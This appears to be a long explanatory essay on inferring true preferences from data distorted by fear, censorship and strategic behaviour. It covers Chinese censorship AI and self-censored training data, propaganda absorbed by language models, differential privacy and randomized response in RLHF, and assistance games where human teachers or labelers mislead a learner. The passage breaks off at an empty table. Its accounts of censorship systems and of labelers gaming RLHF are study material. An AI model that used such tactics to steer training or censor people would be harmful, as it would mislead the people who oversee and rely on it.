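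Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than men and with no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that a just society should guarantee everyone certain capabilities, such as the ability to be healthy and to take part in politics, whether or not people ask for them. People remain free not to use these capabilities, just as someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast.

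Critics reply that calling a preference adaptive makes it easy to overrule people. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating women in restrictive communities as dupes who have absorbed their oppressors' values. A woman who veils may dislike some things about it, value others, and know what she would lose by stopping. She is making the best of her options, and an outsider who dismisses her choice takes away one of the few decisions she has. Serene Khader accepts that some preferences are adaptive, but argues that outsiders should treat the label as a reason to talk with people about what they want, not as permission to decide for them.

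Jayamma's silence alone can't show whether she had adapted, as the critics say. She may have resented her wages and seen no point in complaining, in which case the problem was her job rather than her preferences. But the critics can't show that nobody adapts. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that years after reunification, when there was no East German government left to fear, East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. Decades under that government had apparently changed what they wanted, though this doesn't mean that their preferences were mistaken.

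In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes preferences about work, risk and obedience, and argue that an AI system should be judged partly by how it changes what people want. One of their criteria is that people endorse their values on reflection. This test would help with a habit that someone regrets, but a person who has thoroughly adapted to unequal power may endorse her preference without hesitation.

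Removing fear from the data wouldn't reveal whether repression had changed what people want. Suppose 100 people read the neutral newspaper when someone is watching, and 20 of them choose the dissident one when promised perfect privacy. Those 20 had avoided it out of fear. Some of the other 80 may have always liked the neutral paper, while others may have stopped wanting the dissident one during the years when reading it was dangerous. Both groups make the same choice in private and give the same honest reasons for it.

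A naive learner's wrong estimate can become correct over time if the fear that distorted it also changes the person's private preferences. The reader in the earlier example privately valued the dissident paper 1 unit more than the neutral one, but the learner inferred a gap of −1 from the choices she made while being watched. If fear lowers her liking for the dissident paper by 0.2 units a year, her private gap will be −1 after ten years, matching the learner's original estimate.

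Historical data might show that she used to prefer the dissident paper, but not which preference a system should act on, since she might now regard her younger self as naive. Circumstances also shape the preferences of people who grew up with a free press, so a learner can't simply discard every preference formed that way. A system that recommends articles could leave the choice to her by keeping the dissident paper easy to find without pushing it on her. If she never opens it, the system still won't know whether she adapted or lost interest for other reasons.

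## Censorship models trained on self-censored posts

Chinese social media platforms use AI to find politically sensitive posts, and the AI learns from examples of such posts. If people are afraid to write them, it has few examples to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and uses an experiment to argue that repression makes a government's own AI less accurate.

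Self-censorship is common on these platforms. In a survey for *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4 percent of 523 users of Chinese social media said they censored themselves at least to some extent. Their reasons ranged from avoiding deletion to avoiding a police summons.

### Ten million posts from Weibo

Yang started with about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, the posts date from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. Yang scored every post with a model that a Chinese social media company used to rate political sensitivity. These scores served as the correct answers for the AI in the experiment.

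He then simulated different levels of repression. At higher levels, more users withheld posts that the company's model would flag, or wrote something safer than what they believed. He also simulated a crisis in which users stopped holding back. Finally, he added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's government can't censor.

The AI became less accurate as repression increased, and the drop was larger during the crisis. Training it on more self-censored posts brought only "negligible" improvement, according to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023). The Twitter posts helped significantly more, but Pluralistic reports that the AI still did far worse than one trained on the complete set of posts.

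### Why more posts don't help

Yang's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. An invented example shows why they would occur. Suppose people would write 1,600 sensitive posts a week if nobody were afraid, and that fear stops some kinds more than others:

| Kind of post | Written if nobody is afraid | Share withheld | Left to learn from | Share the AI detects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
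| Complaints about a local official | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 90% |
| Criticism of national policy | 500 | 90% | 50 | 60% |
| Calls for the national leader to resign | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

In an ordinary week, 550 sensitive posts appear and the AI detects 480 of them, or 87 percent. In a crisis, all 1,600 appear and it detects 1,200, or 75 percent. The AI hasn't changed, but it misses 400 posts instead of 70. A test on posts from ordinary weeks would not have shown that the detection rate would fall in a crisis.

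Collecting ten times as many posts would provide 500 examples of policy criticism instead of 50, but still no calls for the leader to resign. If people withhold a share w of some kind of post out of fear, the training data must be 1 / (1 − w) times as large to contain as many examples as it would have without fear. That is 10 times as large if they withhold 90 percent and 100 times as large if they withhold 99 percent, while no amount of data is enough if they withhold every such post.

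The reader of the two newspapers misled a naive learner through her choices. In Yang's experiment, the remaining posts have the right scores, and the errors arise because other posts were never written.

Twitter posts can fill the empty row in the table, but people in China may express the same thought differently. Law (2026) explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that they use puns, euphemisms and words that sound alike to get past the censors. During protests against COVID restrictions in 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper. A model trained on plain calls for resignation on Twitter might not flag a post about blank paper as sensitive.

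### A censor's score is not a preference

The experiment measures how well an AI censors, not how well it discovers what the public thinks, although Pluralistic presents the study as evidence that repression makes AI worse at the second task. A loyal citizen who condemns a protest by name may get a higher sensitivity score than a dissident who posts a noodle recipe, yet an AI could predict both scores perfectly without learning what either person wants.

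Learning people's preferences from their posts is harder than training a censorship model, because a platform can pay staff to label posts as sensitive or harmless, but the staff can't label what the writers privately believe.

The company's scores may not reliably reflect what censors want. *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China* examined a commercial censorship system and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. If the company's model in Yang's study overlooked some kinds of dissent, an AI that also overlooked them would still count as accurate by its scores.

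Fear also affects the benchmark to some extent, though Pluralistic describes users as free to post anything about the pandemic. The rules on pandemic posts may have been new, but users already had years of experience with censorship on other subjects. Anything they avoided writing at the start of the pandemic is missing from both the training posts and the test posts. Yang's experiment therefore compares more self-censorship with less, and it probably understates the damage relative to a society where nobody was afraid.

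The crisis result also depends on the assumption that crises are times "when people reveal their true preferences". This phrase appears in the abstract of an earlier version of the study, Yang (2023), *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, but not in the later abstract. A commenter on Farrell's essay objected that people don't necessarily say what they think during a revolution. Kuran's theory gives a reason, which is that the old government's supporters start hiding their views once the opposition looks likely to win.

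This matters a great deal for value learning, because a learner that took crisis posts as the truth might replace an estimate that was too favorable to the government with one that was too hostile. It hardly matters to a censor, who wants to catch a call for the leader's resignation whether or not the writer means it.

### Keyword lists and language models

Censorship can remain effective even when the AI is less accurate. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, platforms generally automate censorship with keyword lists, which don't require training examples. An employee who hears about the blank-paper protests can add "blank paper" to the list that afternoon, though this will also block some stationery advertisements. Law also reports that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases.

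The technology has also changed since Yang's first version. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how China now uses large language models to automate censorship. A model trained on political arguments from many countries can follow a written description of what to look for, so it may recognize a call for a leader's resignation without having seen one on Weibo. Law's claim that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read" is therefore probably too strong. This is still consistent with Yang's finding about Twitter, because these models learn from much more outside text than he added.

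### Facial recognition and unrest

Another paper, *AI-tocracy*, by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, seems to contradict Yang. It combines data on AI companies, government contracts and unrest across China since the early 2010s. Local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also innovated more. ScienceBlog quotes the paper's conclusion that "AI innovation entrenches the regime".

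The two findings are compatible because the systems learn from different data. A dissident who is too afraid to post her opinions still walks past cameras that record her face. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that AI helps governments identify people already under suspicion, but argue that it is far less reliable at finding unknown opponents among millions of citizens.

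Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. They write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Greater accuracy could, since a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms. But that accuracy is hard to reach with so few known opponents to learn from, especially when fear makes other opponents act like everyone else.

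Cameras that reduce unrest may even make Yang's problem worse. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, which can fall while discontent stays the same. If cameras deter people from protesting, they may also deter them from complaining online, so an AI that reads posts would have fewer complaints to learn from. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that governments exaggerate what their AI can do, so people censor themselves even where nobody is monitoring them. Local officials also distort the data by hiding incidents from leaders who demand stability.

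The studies point in different directions on whether AI makes rulers safer overall. Beraja and colleagues have direct evidence that purchases of AI reduced unrest, while Yang's experiment doesn't measure political outcomes. But a sudden revolution is too rare for a study of local unrest to rule out. Another reader of Farrell's essay doubted that China's government needs especially good data on public opinion, because it has stayed in power since 1949 using reports from local officials and informants.

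### Censored text in models built elsewhere

Developers in democracies also train AI on text that people wrote under censorship. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how text from democracies improves autocrats' censorship and text from autocracies influences AI built in democracies. Text from autocracies is hard to avoid in Chinese, because more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China (Yang, 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia.

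Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a language model on text that survives censorship and self-censorship. Such a model may be less likely to reflect prohibited views.

Propaganda in training data adds to the problem. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how text from China's state-coordinated media affects language models. Fortune (2026) reports that they found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent.

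Silence and propaganda need different corrections. Suppose 30 of 100 citizens privately criticize a policy, but 25 of them say nothing. If everyone else writes one honest post, 5 of the 75 posts are critical, or about 7 percent. If the government then adds 75 posts of praise, the share falls to about 3 percent. A developer who recognized all the propaganda could delete it, but this would only bring the share back to 7 percent, and the developer couldn't tell from the remaining posts that the true figure was 30 percent.

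### Judging whether outsiders are comparable

Posts from abroad could supply the missing opinions, as Twitter did for Yang, but they are more useful for training a censorship model than for inferring preferences. A censorship model mainly has to recognize criticism, so it can be trained on posts by exiles who are far more critical than people at home. Inferring preferences also requires estimating how common the criticism is at home, and exiles' posts can't show that unless the exiles resemble the people who stayed.

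Suppose 47 percent of Chinese-language posts abroad criticize the policy, compared with 7 percent at home. If fear explains the whole 40-point gap, the true share of critics at home is 47 percent. If the gap exists only because critics are more likely to leave the country or get around its internet controls, the true share is 7 percent. To reach the correct figure of 30 percent, the learner would have to attribute 23 points of the gap to fear and 17 to differences between the two groups, but it can't determine that split from the posts alone.

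Someone therefore has to use other evidence to judge how similar the groups are. One check is to compare what they write about subjects that nobody is afraid to discuss, such as food or football, much as researchers in Russia asked about Castro as well as Putin. If the groups differ on those subjects, the learner shouldn't treat them as interchangeable. Even if they write alike, they may still differ in their politics, which could be why some of them left.

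Following the same people before and after they move abroad would be more informative, because it would remove the differences between those who leave and those who stay. But moving also gives people new friends and news sources, which may change their opinions. The people who move might also have been unusually afraid, so the change in their posts wouldn't show how much other people hide.

The outside data must also come from people whom the observer can't punish, and using a foreign website doesn't guarantee that. People may adapt their writing there too once they know who is reading. Law, for example, advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly so that the government can't collect their coded language. An exile whose parents still live in Shanghai might write as cautiously on Twitter as she did on Weibo. A learner that used her Twitter posts as its unobserved benchmark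 would find no difference and miss her self-censorship on both platforms.

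## Privacy as a way to learn true preferences

An observer could collect less data on the people it already watches, instead of looking for people it can't punish. If those people stopped acting for an audience, the remaining data might be a better guide to what they want. Alice, the privacy-conscious blog reader, would follow her true ranking if her choices revealed nothing.

Ali and Bénabou's *Image versus Information* (2020) studies a related trade-off, in which an authority uses publicity to make people behave better but also wants to learn what they value.

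### Donations to a park

Suppose a town collects donations for a park. Residents give partly because they are generous, partly because they like parks, and partly because their neighbors may find out. The town sees only the total and uses it to decide how much public money to add. Publishing donors' names would raise more money but make it harder to tell from the total how much residents care about the park.

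In a simple version of the model, a resident who donates an amount a gets

(v + θ)·a + (w + θ)·G − ½a² + x·μ·(R − v̄)

The first term is her satisfaction from giving, where v is her general generosity and θ is how much she values the park. G is the total residents and the town spend on the park, and each unit of it is worth w + θ to her. Giving a reduces her payoff by ½a². R is her neighbors' estimate of her generosity, v̄ is the average generosity, and μ is how much she cares about the difference between R and v̄. The town chooses x, the degree of publicity, and wants to learn the average θ.

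Her donation hardly changes G, so she ignores that term. Giving one more unit brings her v + θ in satisfaction and costs her a. It also raises her neighbors' estimate of her generosity, but by less than one unit, because she might simply like parks. Call this increase ξ. If generosity accounts for half of the variation in donations, ξ is 0.5. She keeps giving until the gains equal the cost, which happens at

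a = v + θ + x·ξ·μ

Publicity therefore adds x·ξ·μ to her donation. If everyone cares equally about reputation, it adds the same amount to the average donation. The town knows v̄, x and ξ, but it has to guess μ. If it expects the value μ̄, it subtracts v̄ + x·ξ·μ̄ from the average donation and gets

estimated θ = true average θ + x·ξ·(μ − μ̄)

If concern for reputation, μ, never changed, the town could publish every name and still recover θ exactly. But μ can shift unpredictably, for instance when public shaming spreads on social media, and more publicity magnifies the resulting error in the town's estimate of θ. Differences between residents don't cause this error, because they cancel out in the total.

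In the table below, μ averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and ξ is 0.5. The town also has other evidence about θ, with a typical error of 1.

| Publicity x | Average extra donation for reputation | Typical error in θ from donations | Weight on donations when combined with other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 20% |

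A system designed only to learn what people value would keep their behavior fully private (x = 0). Ali and Bénabou mention a possible exception in which publicity can sometimes bring out differences between people when many of them would otherwise do exactly the same thing.

### How much publicity is best

A town that also wants donations has to balance the extra money against two costs. Swings in concern for reputation make people give too much in some years and too little in others, and the town misspends its own money when it misjudges θ. The best degree of publicity satisfies

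x = μ̄·ω / ( ξ·[ λ·(μ̄² + σ²) + (φ·σ·γ)² / ((1 − λ)·k) ] )

Here ω is how much more the town values an extra donation than residents are willing to give unprompted, and σ is the standard deviation of μ. The town puts weight λ on residents' welfare and gains φ from each unit spent on the park. k is the town's cost of paying for the park relative to residents' cost. The last column of the table gives γ, which depends on x.

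Suppose λ and φ are ½, ω is 1, and k is 0.2, so the town can pay for the park cheaply. If concern for reputation never varied, the town would choose x = 2. If it varied, but the town learned its value before spending any money, x would be 1.6. If the town never learned its value, x would fall to about 1. With k = 1, the town would spend less on the park whatever it learned, so information would matter less and x would be about 1.5.

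The town should also allow more privacy when its other evidence is poor. Ali and Bénabou conclude that a fast-changing society should generally have more privacy than a static one. In a village where everyone watches everyone else, people may keep following a norm that few still believe in, and laws based on their behavior will be slow to change.

The model covers privacy from neighbors, and the town in it does not want to punish anyone. Someone who fears the town itself needs a different kind of protection.

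### Answers hidden by a coin

If the town asks residents directly what they want, they may lie when the truth is embarrassing or dangerous. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed that respondents disguise their answers by using a chance device out of the interviewer's sight.

In a common version, the respondent tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Suppose the question is whether she opposes the government, and a share s of people do. Then

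share saying yes = ½·s + ¼

If 35 percent say yes, the true share is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20 percent. Only the respondent knows whether an answer came from the coin.

The randomized survey needs about 5.7 times as many people as a direct question answered honestly to reach the same precision. The variance of its estimate is 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.5², or 0.91, divided by the number of respondents. For the direct question, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, divided by the same number. Warner's original design used a spinner, but one version of it has exactly the same statistics as this survey.

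This tradeoff can be worthwhile if people would otherwise lie. If half of the opponents deny their opposition when asked directly, a direct survey will give an estimate of about 10 percent, however many people take part. A randomized survey of 1,000 people will give about 20 percent, with a margin of error of 6 points, provided they all follow the instructions.

### Local differential privacy

The coin gives only partial protection. Opponents say yes 75 percent of the time and supporters 25 percent, so a yes raises the probability that a particular person is an opponent from 20 to 43 percent. Local differential privacy is a general way to limit how much a report can reveal. A method R of scrambling answers satisfies it if, for any two true answers y and y′ and any set S of possible reports,

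P(R(y) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(R(y′) is in S)

Any report is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. In the coin version, the ratio is 75/25 = 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. "Local" means the data are scrambled before they reach the observer. In central differential privacy, the observer or its computers receive the true data and add noise to the published results.

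*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies randomized response to the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. When a person says which of two outputs she prefers, the method reverses her answer with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1), or one quarter in the coin example.

The reader of the two newspapers picks the dissident paper 73 percent of the time when alone. If a device randomly reversed a quarter of all the reader's choices, the learner would see the dissident paper picked 62 percent of the time. A learner that didn't know about the reversals would infer a gap of 0.47 instead of 1, which has the right sign but is too small. A learner that knew the reversal rate could correct for it and recover the true gap. Randomized response thus replaces the unknown effect of fear with noise that the learner can correct for.

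Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, prove that, for their method, privacy adds a separate term to the usual statistical error. Privacy reduces accuracy more when each person supplies many answers. If someone answers the same question ten times with new coin tosses, an opponent will say yes about 7.5 times on average and a supporter about 2.5, so the pattern may reveal the person's true view. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) warns that existing methods either protect frequent contributors less or add so much noise that the model performs worse. These contributors' feedback can be sensitive, since it may reveal their investment strategies or appetite for risk.

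Apple uses a similar method to learn from prompts for Genmoji, a feature that makes emoji from descriptions such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". It asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. This protects people with unusual requests, but Apple can't learn from those requests.

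*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google's Recorder app encrypts some users' transcripts and sends them to protected hardware, where a language model sorts them by topic. Google receives only totals, with noise added after the sorting. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a way to summarize chatbot conversations with similar privacy guarantees.

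Apple and the Recorder app collect these data only from users who opt in, so the data may leave out the people with the most to hide. The same can happen with a recording that employees can pause.

### A promise that the observer may break

Privacy changes people's behavior only if they believe they have it. A government that wants honest answers has a reason to promise privacy before people speak. Once they have spoken, it may gain more by using the answers against them. People who expect this will keep hiding their views. Ali and Bénabou set this problem aside by assuming an authority that keeps its commitments.

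The more power an observer has, the more credible its promise of privacy must be. The newspaper reader values the dissident paper 1 unit more than the neutral one, so she will prefer to read it only if the chance of a broken promise times the penalty is less than 1. If the penalty is a loss of 2 units, the chance must be below 50 percent. If the penalty is prison, a loss of 1,000 units, she must be more than 99.9 percent sure that the promise will hold. Otherwise she will choose the neutral paper even when promised privacy.

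An observer that wants honest answers again next year has some reason to keep its word. That may be enough for a polling company, but a government facing a revolt may care more about finding its opponents now.

If the respondent tosses the coin herself, nobody can later tell from her answer what she believes. A new government that seized the files would learn only that she said yes. But it could still punish everyone who said yes, even though only 43 percent of them were opponents. If people answered truthfully only 10 percent of the time and tossed a coin otherwise, opponents would make up only 23 percent of those who said yes, but the survey would need about 156 times as many people for the same precision as a direct survey answered honestly.

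Google tries to make the promise checkable. Lagzdin and Ramage explain that each device approves specific processing steps when it uploads the data, and the hardware releases the decryption keys only for those steps. Google therefore can't simply decide later to read the transcripts. Outsiders can inspect the code and verify that the hardware is running it, though Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses. Users must also trust the app that uploads the data, which Google also makes, and few of them will check any of this.

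### Do people tell the truth?

The evidence on randomized response is mixed. Blume, Lai and Lim found in a laboratory experiment (*Eliciting Private Information with Noise*) that people answered truthfully significantly more often with randomization than without. A review of earlier studies, most of them conducted in person or on paper, found that randomized response was more accurate than direct questions on average, though the results varied a lot.

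*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) compared people's answers about cheating with how much they had actually cheated. The researchers recruited 6,505 people online, and some of them played a game in which they privately predicted a die roll and won $2 if they said they had been right. One in six should win by luck, so the researchers could calculate from the number of extra winners that about 25 percent of players had cheated. When they asked players directly, the estimate was below 5 percent. A version of randomized response in which chance determined whether people answered truthfully or gave a prescribed answer did no better.

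Another version, called the crosswise model, asks people only whether they would give the same answer to a sensitive question and a harmless one. It produced a higher estimate, about 15 percent, but it also wrongly counted about 11 percent of the honest players as cheaters, so a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The players were anonymous and risked nothing by confessing, so the experiment can't show how well these methods work for people who fear punishment.

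One reason for the failures is that innocent people may not want to say yes when the coin flip requires it. In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found in nine experiments that people worried such an answer would look like a confession. In the coin version above, about 25 percent should say yes even if nobody opposes the government. If only 20 percent do, the estimate is −10 percent. John and colleagues got negative estimates in several experiments. The problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable.

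Fear of retaliation can make this worse. Suppose 5 of 100 factory workers want to report harassment, and the survey instructs a random 19 of the other 95 to say yes as well. If everyone complies, 24 people say yes, but only 5 of them are reporting harassment. If those 19 say no because they are afraid of their supervisor, every yes is a real complaint, and the 5 have no protection.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) avoided this by building the noise into the recording system. They surveyed 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about their direct supervisors. For a random group of workers, the system recorded every yes correctly but changed a fifth of the noes to yes. If 24 percent of the recorded answers were yes, the share of workers who had actually answered yes would be (24 − 20) / 80, or 5 percent.

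| Harassment by supervisor | Reported without added noise | Increase with added noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Neither spending more time building rapport nor leaving out questions about workers' teams had a significant effect. The study is the best evidence here that a privacy guarantee can work when people have something to fear, although the researchers couldn't check the complaints against what supervisors had done. The script also told workers that it was safe to report an issue, so some of them may have responded to that assurance rather than to the noise.

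The workers also had an intermediary, a research institute that called them outside working hours. The manufacturer's senior managers saw only combined results, and the promise didn't come from the supervisors whom workers feared. Boudreau and colleagues stress that respondents must trust the surveyor when a machine adds the noise. A citizen who believes that the government controls the surveyor has no such intermediary.

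Even without such fears, a formal guarantee may not persuade people. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), 47.8 percent of participants agreed to share highly sensitive information after reading a description of differential privacy. About 61 percent of those who shared cited the protection as at least part of their reason, while about a third of those who refused said they distrusted it. *I need a better description* (2021) found that telling people the risk of certain disclosures was low rather than high didn't significantly change their willingness to share. If people don't respond to a stronger guarantee, it will still protect their data, but it won't make them share more honest data.

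### Shares, not individuals

Like list experiments, randomized response estimates how common a preference is in a group. A publisher could use the 20 percent figure to decide how many dissident articles to print, but a system choosing an article for one reader would have only her "yes" answer, which implies a 43 percent chance that she is an opponent. More certainty about her would help the system but also help a policeman who obtained the record.

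Some decisions require only group figures. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that in 72 percent of production teams, a supervisor had threatened at least one worker, so the manufacturer couldn't solve the problem by firing a few supervisors. It could retrain all its supervisors without knowing who had complained. But if one worker needed to move to another team, someone would have to know who she was.

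## Assistance games and feedback from people with reasons to mislead

An AI can also keep observing people and model each person as a player who knows the AI is learning from her and chooses her behavior accordingly. If she shares the AI's goal, she will try to teach it, and observation will improve its estimate of her preferences. But she may mislead it if she wants something its other users don't, or if she fears whoever controls it.

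### A reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The two share the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. She has no reason to deceive the robot because its mistakes also reduce her reward.

In the paper's example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and the robot initially considers every split of a total value of 1 equally likely.

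| The human makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.1 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she should make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A naive learner would conclude that she values paperclips and staples equally, because only then would someone working alone make one of each. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot infers that her value lies in that range.

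Being watched helps her more when her preference is strong. If she values a paperclip at 0.9, a robot that hadn't watched her would make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. After seeing her make two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 81 to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated humans who steered a robot around a map to show it which places were valuable. A human who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one who was trying to teach the robot also visited the second-best spot. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of values, the robot did better after being steered along the teaching routes.

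Assistance games are hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made solving them exponentially faster and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds, but it still assumes that they share an objective.

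### Expecting lessons from someone who isn't teaching

A robot that expects teaching can read too much into ordinary behavior. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that learns whether it may cross the grass by watching someone walk. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts out 50 percent sure that grass is forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, becomes 67 percent sure. A robot that expects teaching becomes certain, even though grass may be allowed.

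Milli and Dragan prove that, when a human and a robot share a payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching does no better than one that wrongly assumes the human is not. A literal robot, which assumes no teaching, is by definition the best partner for a human who doesn't teach, so replacing it with a robot that expects teaching cannot improve the result. If the human teaches and the robot remains literal, they do at least as well as when the human doesn't teach, because the model assumes that people teach in a way that helps a literal robot.

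They then tested both robots on routes that 60 online participants had drawn through grids of colored tiles, where each color was either safe or took away points. Participants earned two cents a point. Some were also told that another person would study their route and that this person's points would be added to their bonus. The literal robot inferred the safe colors at least as well as the other robot, even from people who were trying to teach.

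One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 percent. This was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so people must also differ from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

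Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that better predicts people's behavior is worse at inferring what they want. The learner assumes that two preferences are equally common, although one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model happens to offset that mistake. A learner could likewise misread the preferences of people acting out of fear if it judged its model only by how well it predicted their behavior while they were watched.

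Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the robot that expects the human to teach it through her actions. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The human wants either both new blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a 25 percent chance. If she puts her block at the side, a literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, raises that chance to only 40 percent because the move suits both shapes. It therefore puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot puts its own at the side, so she gets the second shape either way.

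A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have started at the top. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for the first shape. If people want the first shape 25 percent of the time, the team builds the right one this often:

| | Literal robot | Robot that expects teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human teaches | 75% | 100% |
| Human doesn't teach | 75% | 62.5% |

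The table matches Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the literal robot's 75 percent consists entirely of people who want the second shape, and those who want the first never get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects teaching is safer in this respect because it responds more to what people do. Their main result covers only games in which each goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by sending it.

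### Several people who share a robot

People who share a robot may want different things from it, which gives each a reason to mislead it. Suppose a robot sets an office thermostat to the average of the temperatures that two workers choose. One wants 22 degrees and the other chooses 18. If the first worker chooses 26, the average is 22. The second can respond by choosing 10, and soon both are choosing opposite ends of the dial. The robot can then tell which worker wants the office warmer, but not what temperature either prefers.

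*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) treats each demonstration as a vote to show that this problem is hard to avoid. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, establishes that when voters may have any preferences, every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes either lets one voter always decide or sometimes rewards lying. Adding chance doesn't help much, because a rule that never rewards lying must then amount to a lottery over rules under which one person decides or only two outcomes are possible.

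In a simulation, Fickinger and colleagues computed the best route for a person to show a robot that also served someone else. She did best by showing the route she really preferred if the two people had similar tastes, but otherwise she did better by exaggerating her preferences.

The theorem applies when the demonstration matters little to the person giving it. People are more honest when the demonstration affects them directly. Suppose three people vote on lunch, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The others vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she gains 0.07 by voting for her second choice instead. If she also had to eat today whatever she voted for, she would lose 0.1 by lying, which is more than she would gain, so she would vote honestly.

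Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, calculate that this reduces the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie from a third to a ninth. If the demonstration matters enough relative to what the robot does later, nobody gains by lying under any rule.

Even honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best compromise. If three people have different favorite dishes and each orders their own every day, the robot never learns that all three like pizza almost as much. The first paper's solution is for the robot to carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that they have to reveal their second choice next.

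### One labeler against the rest

The labelers who compare chatbot responses for RLHF also share a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one of them can gain by lying. Suppose the first labeler values only brevity and the second only warmth. The method estimates how much each labeler values each response and picks the response with the highest total.

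| | Worth to first labeler | Worth to second labeler | Honest total | First labeler's false report | Total after the lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
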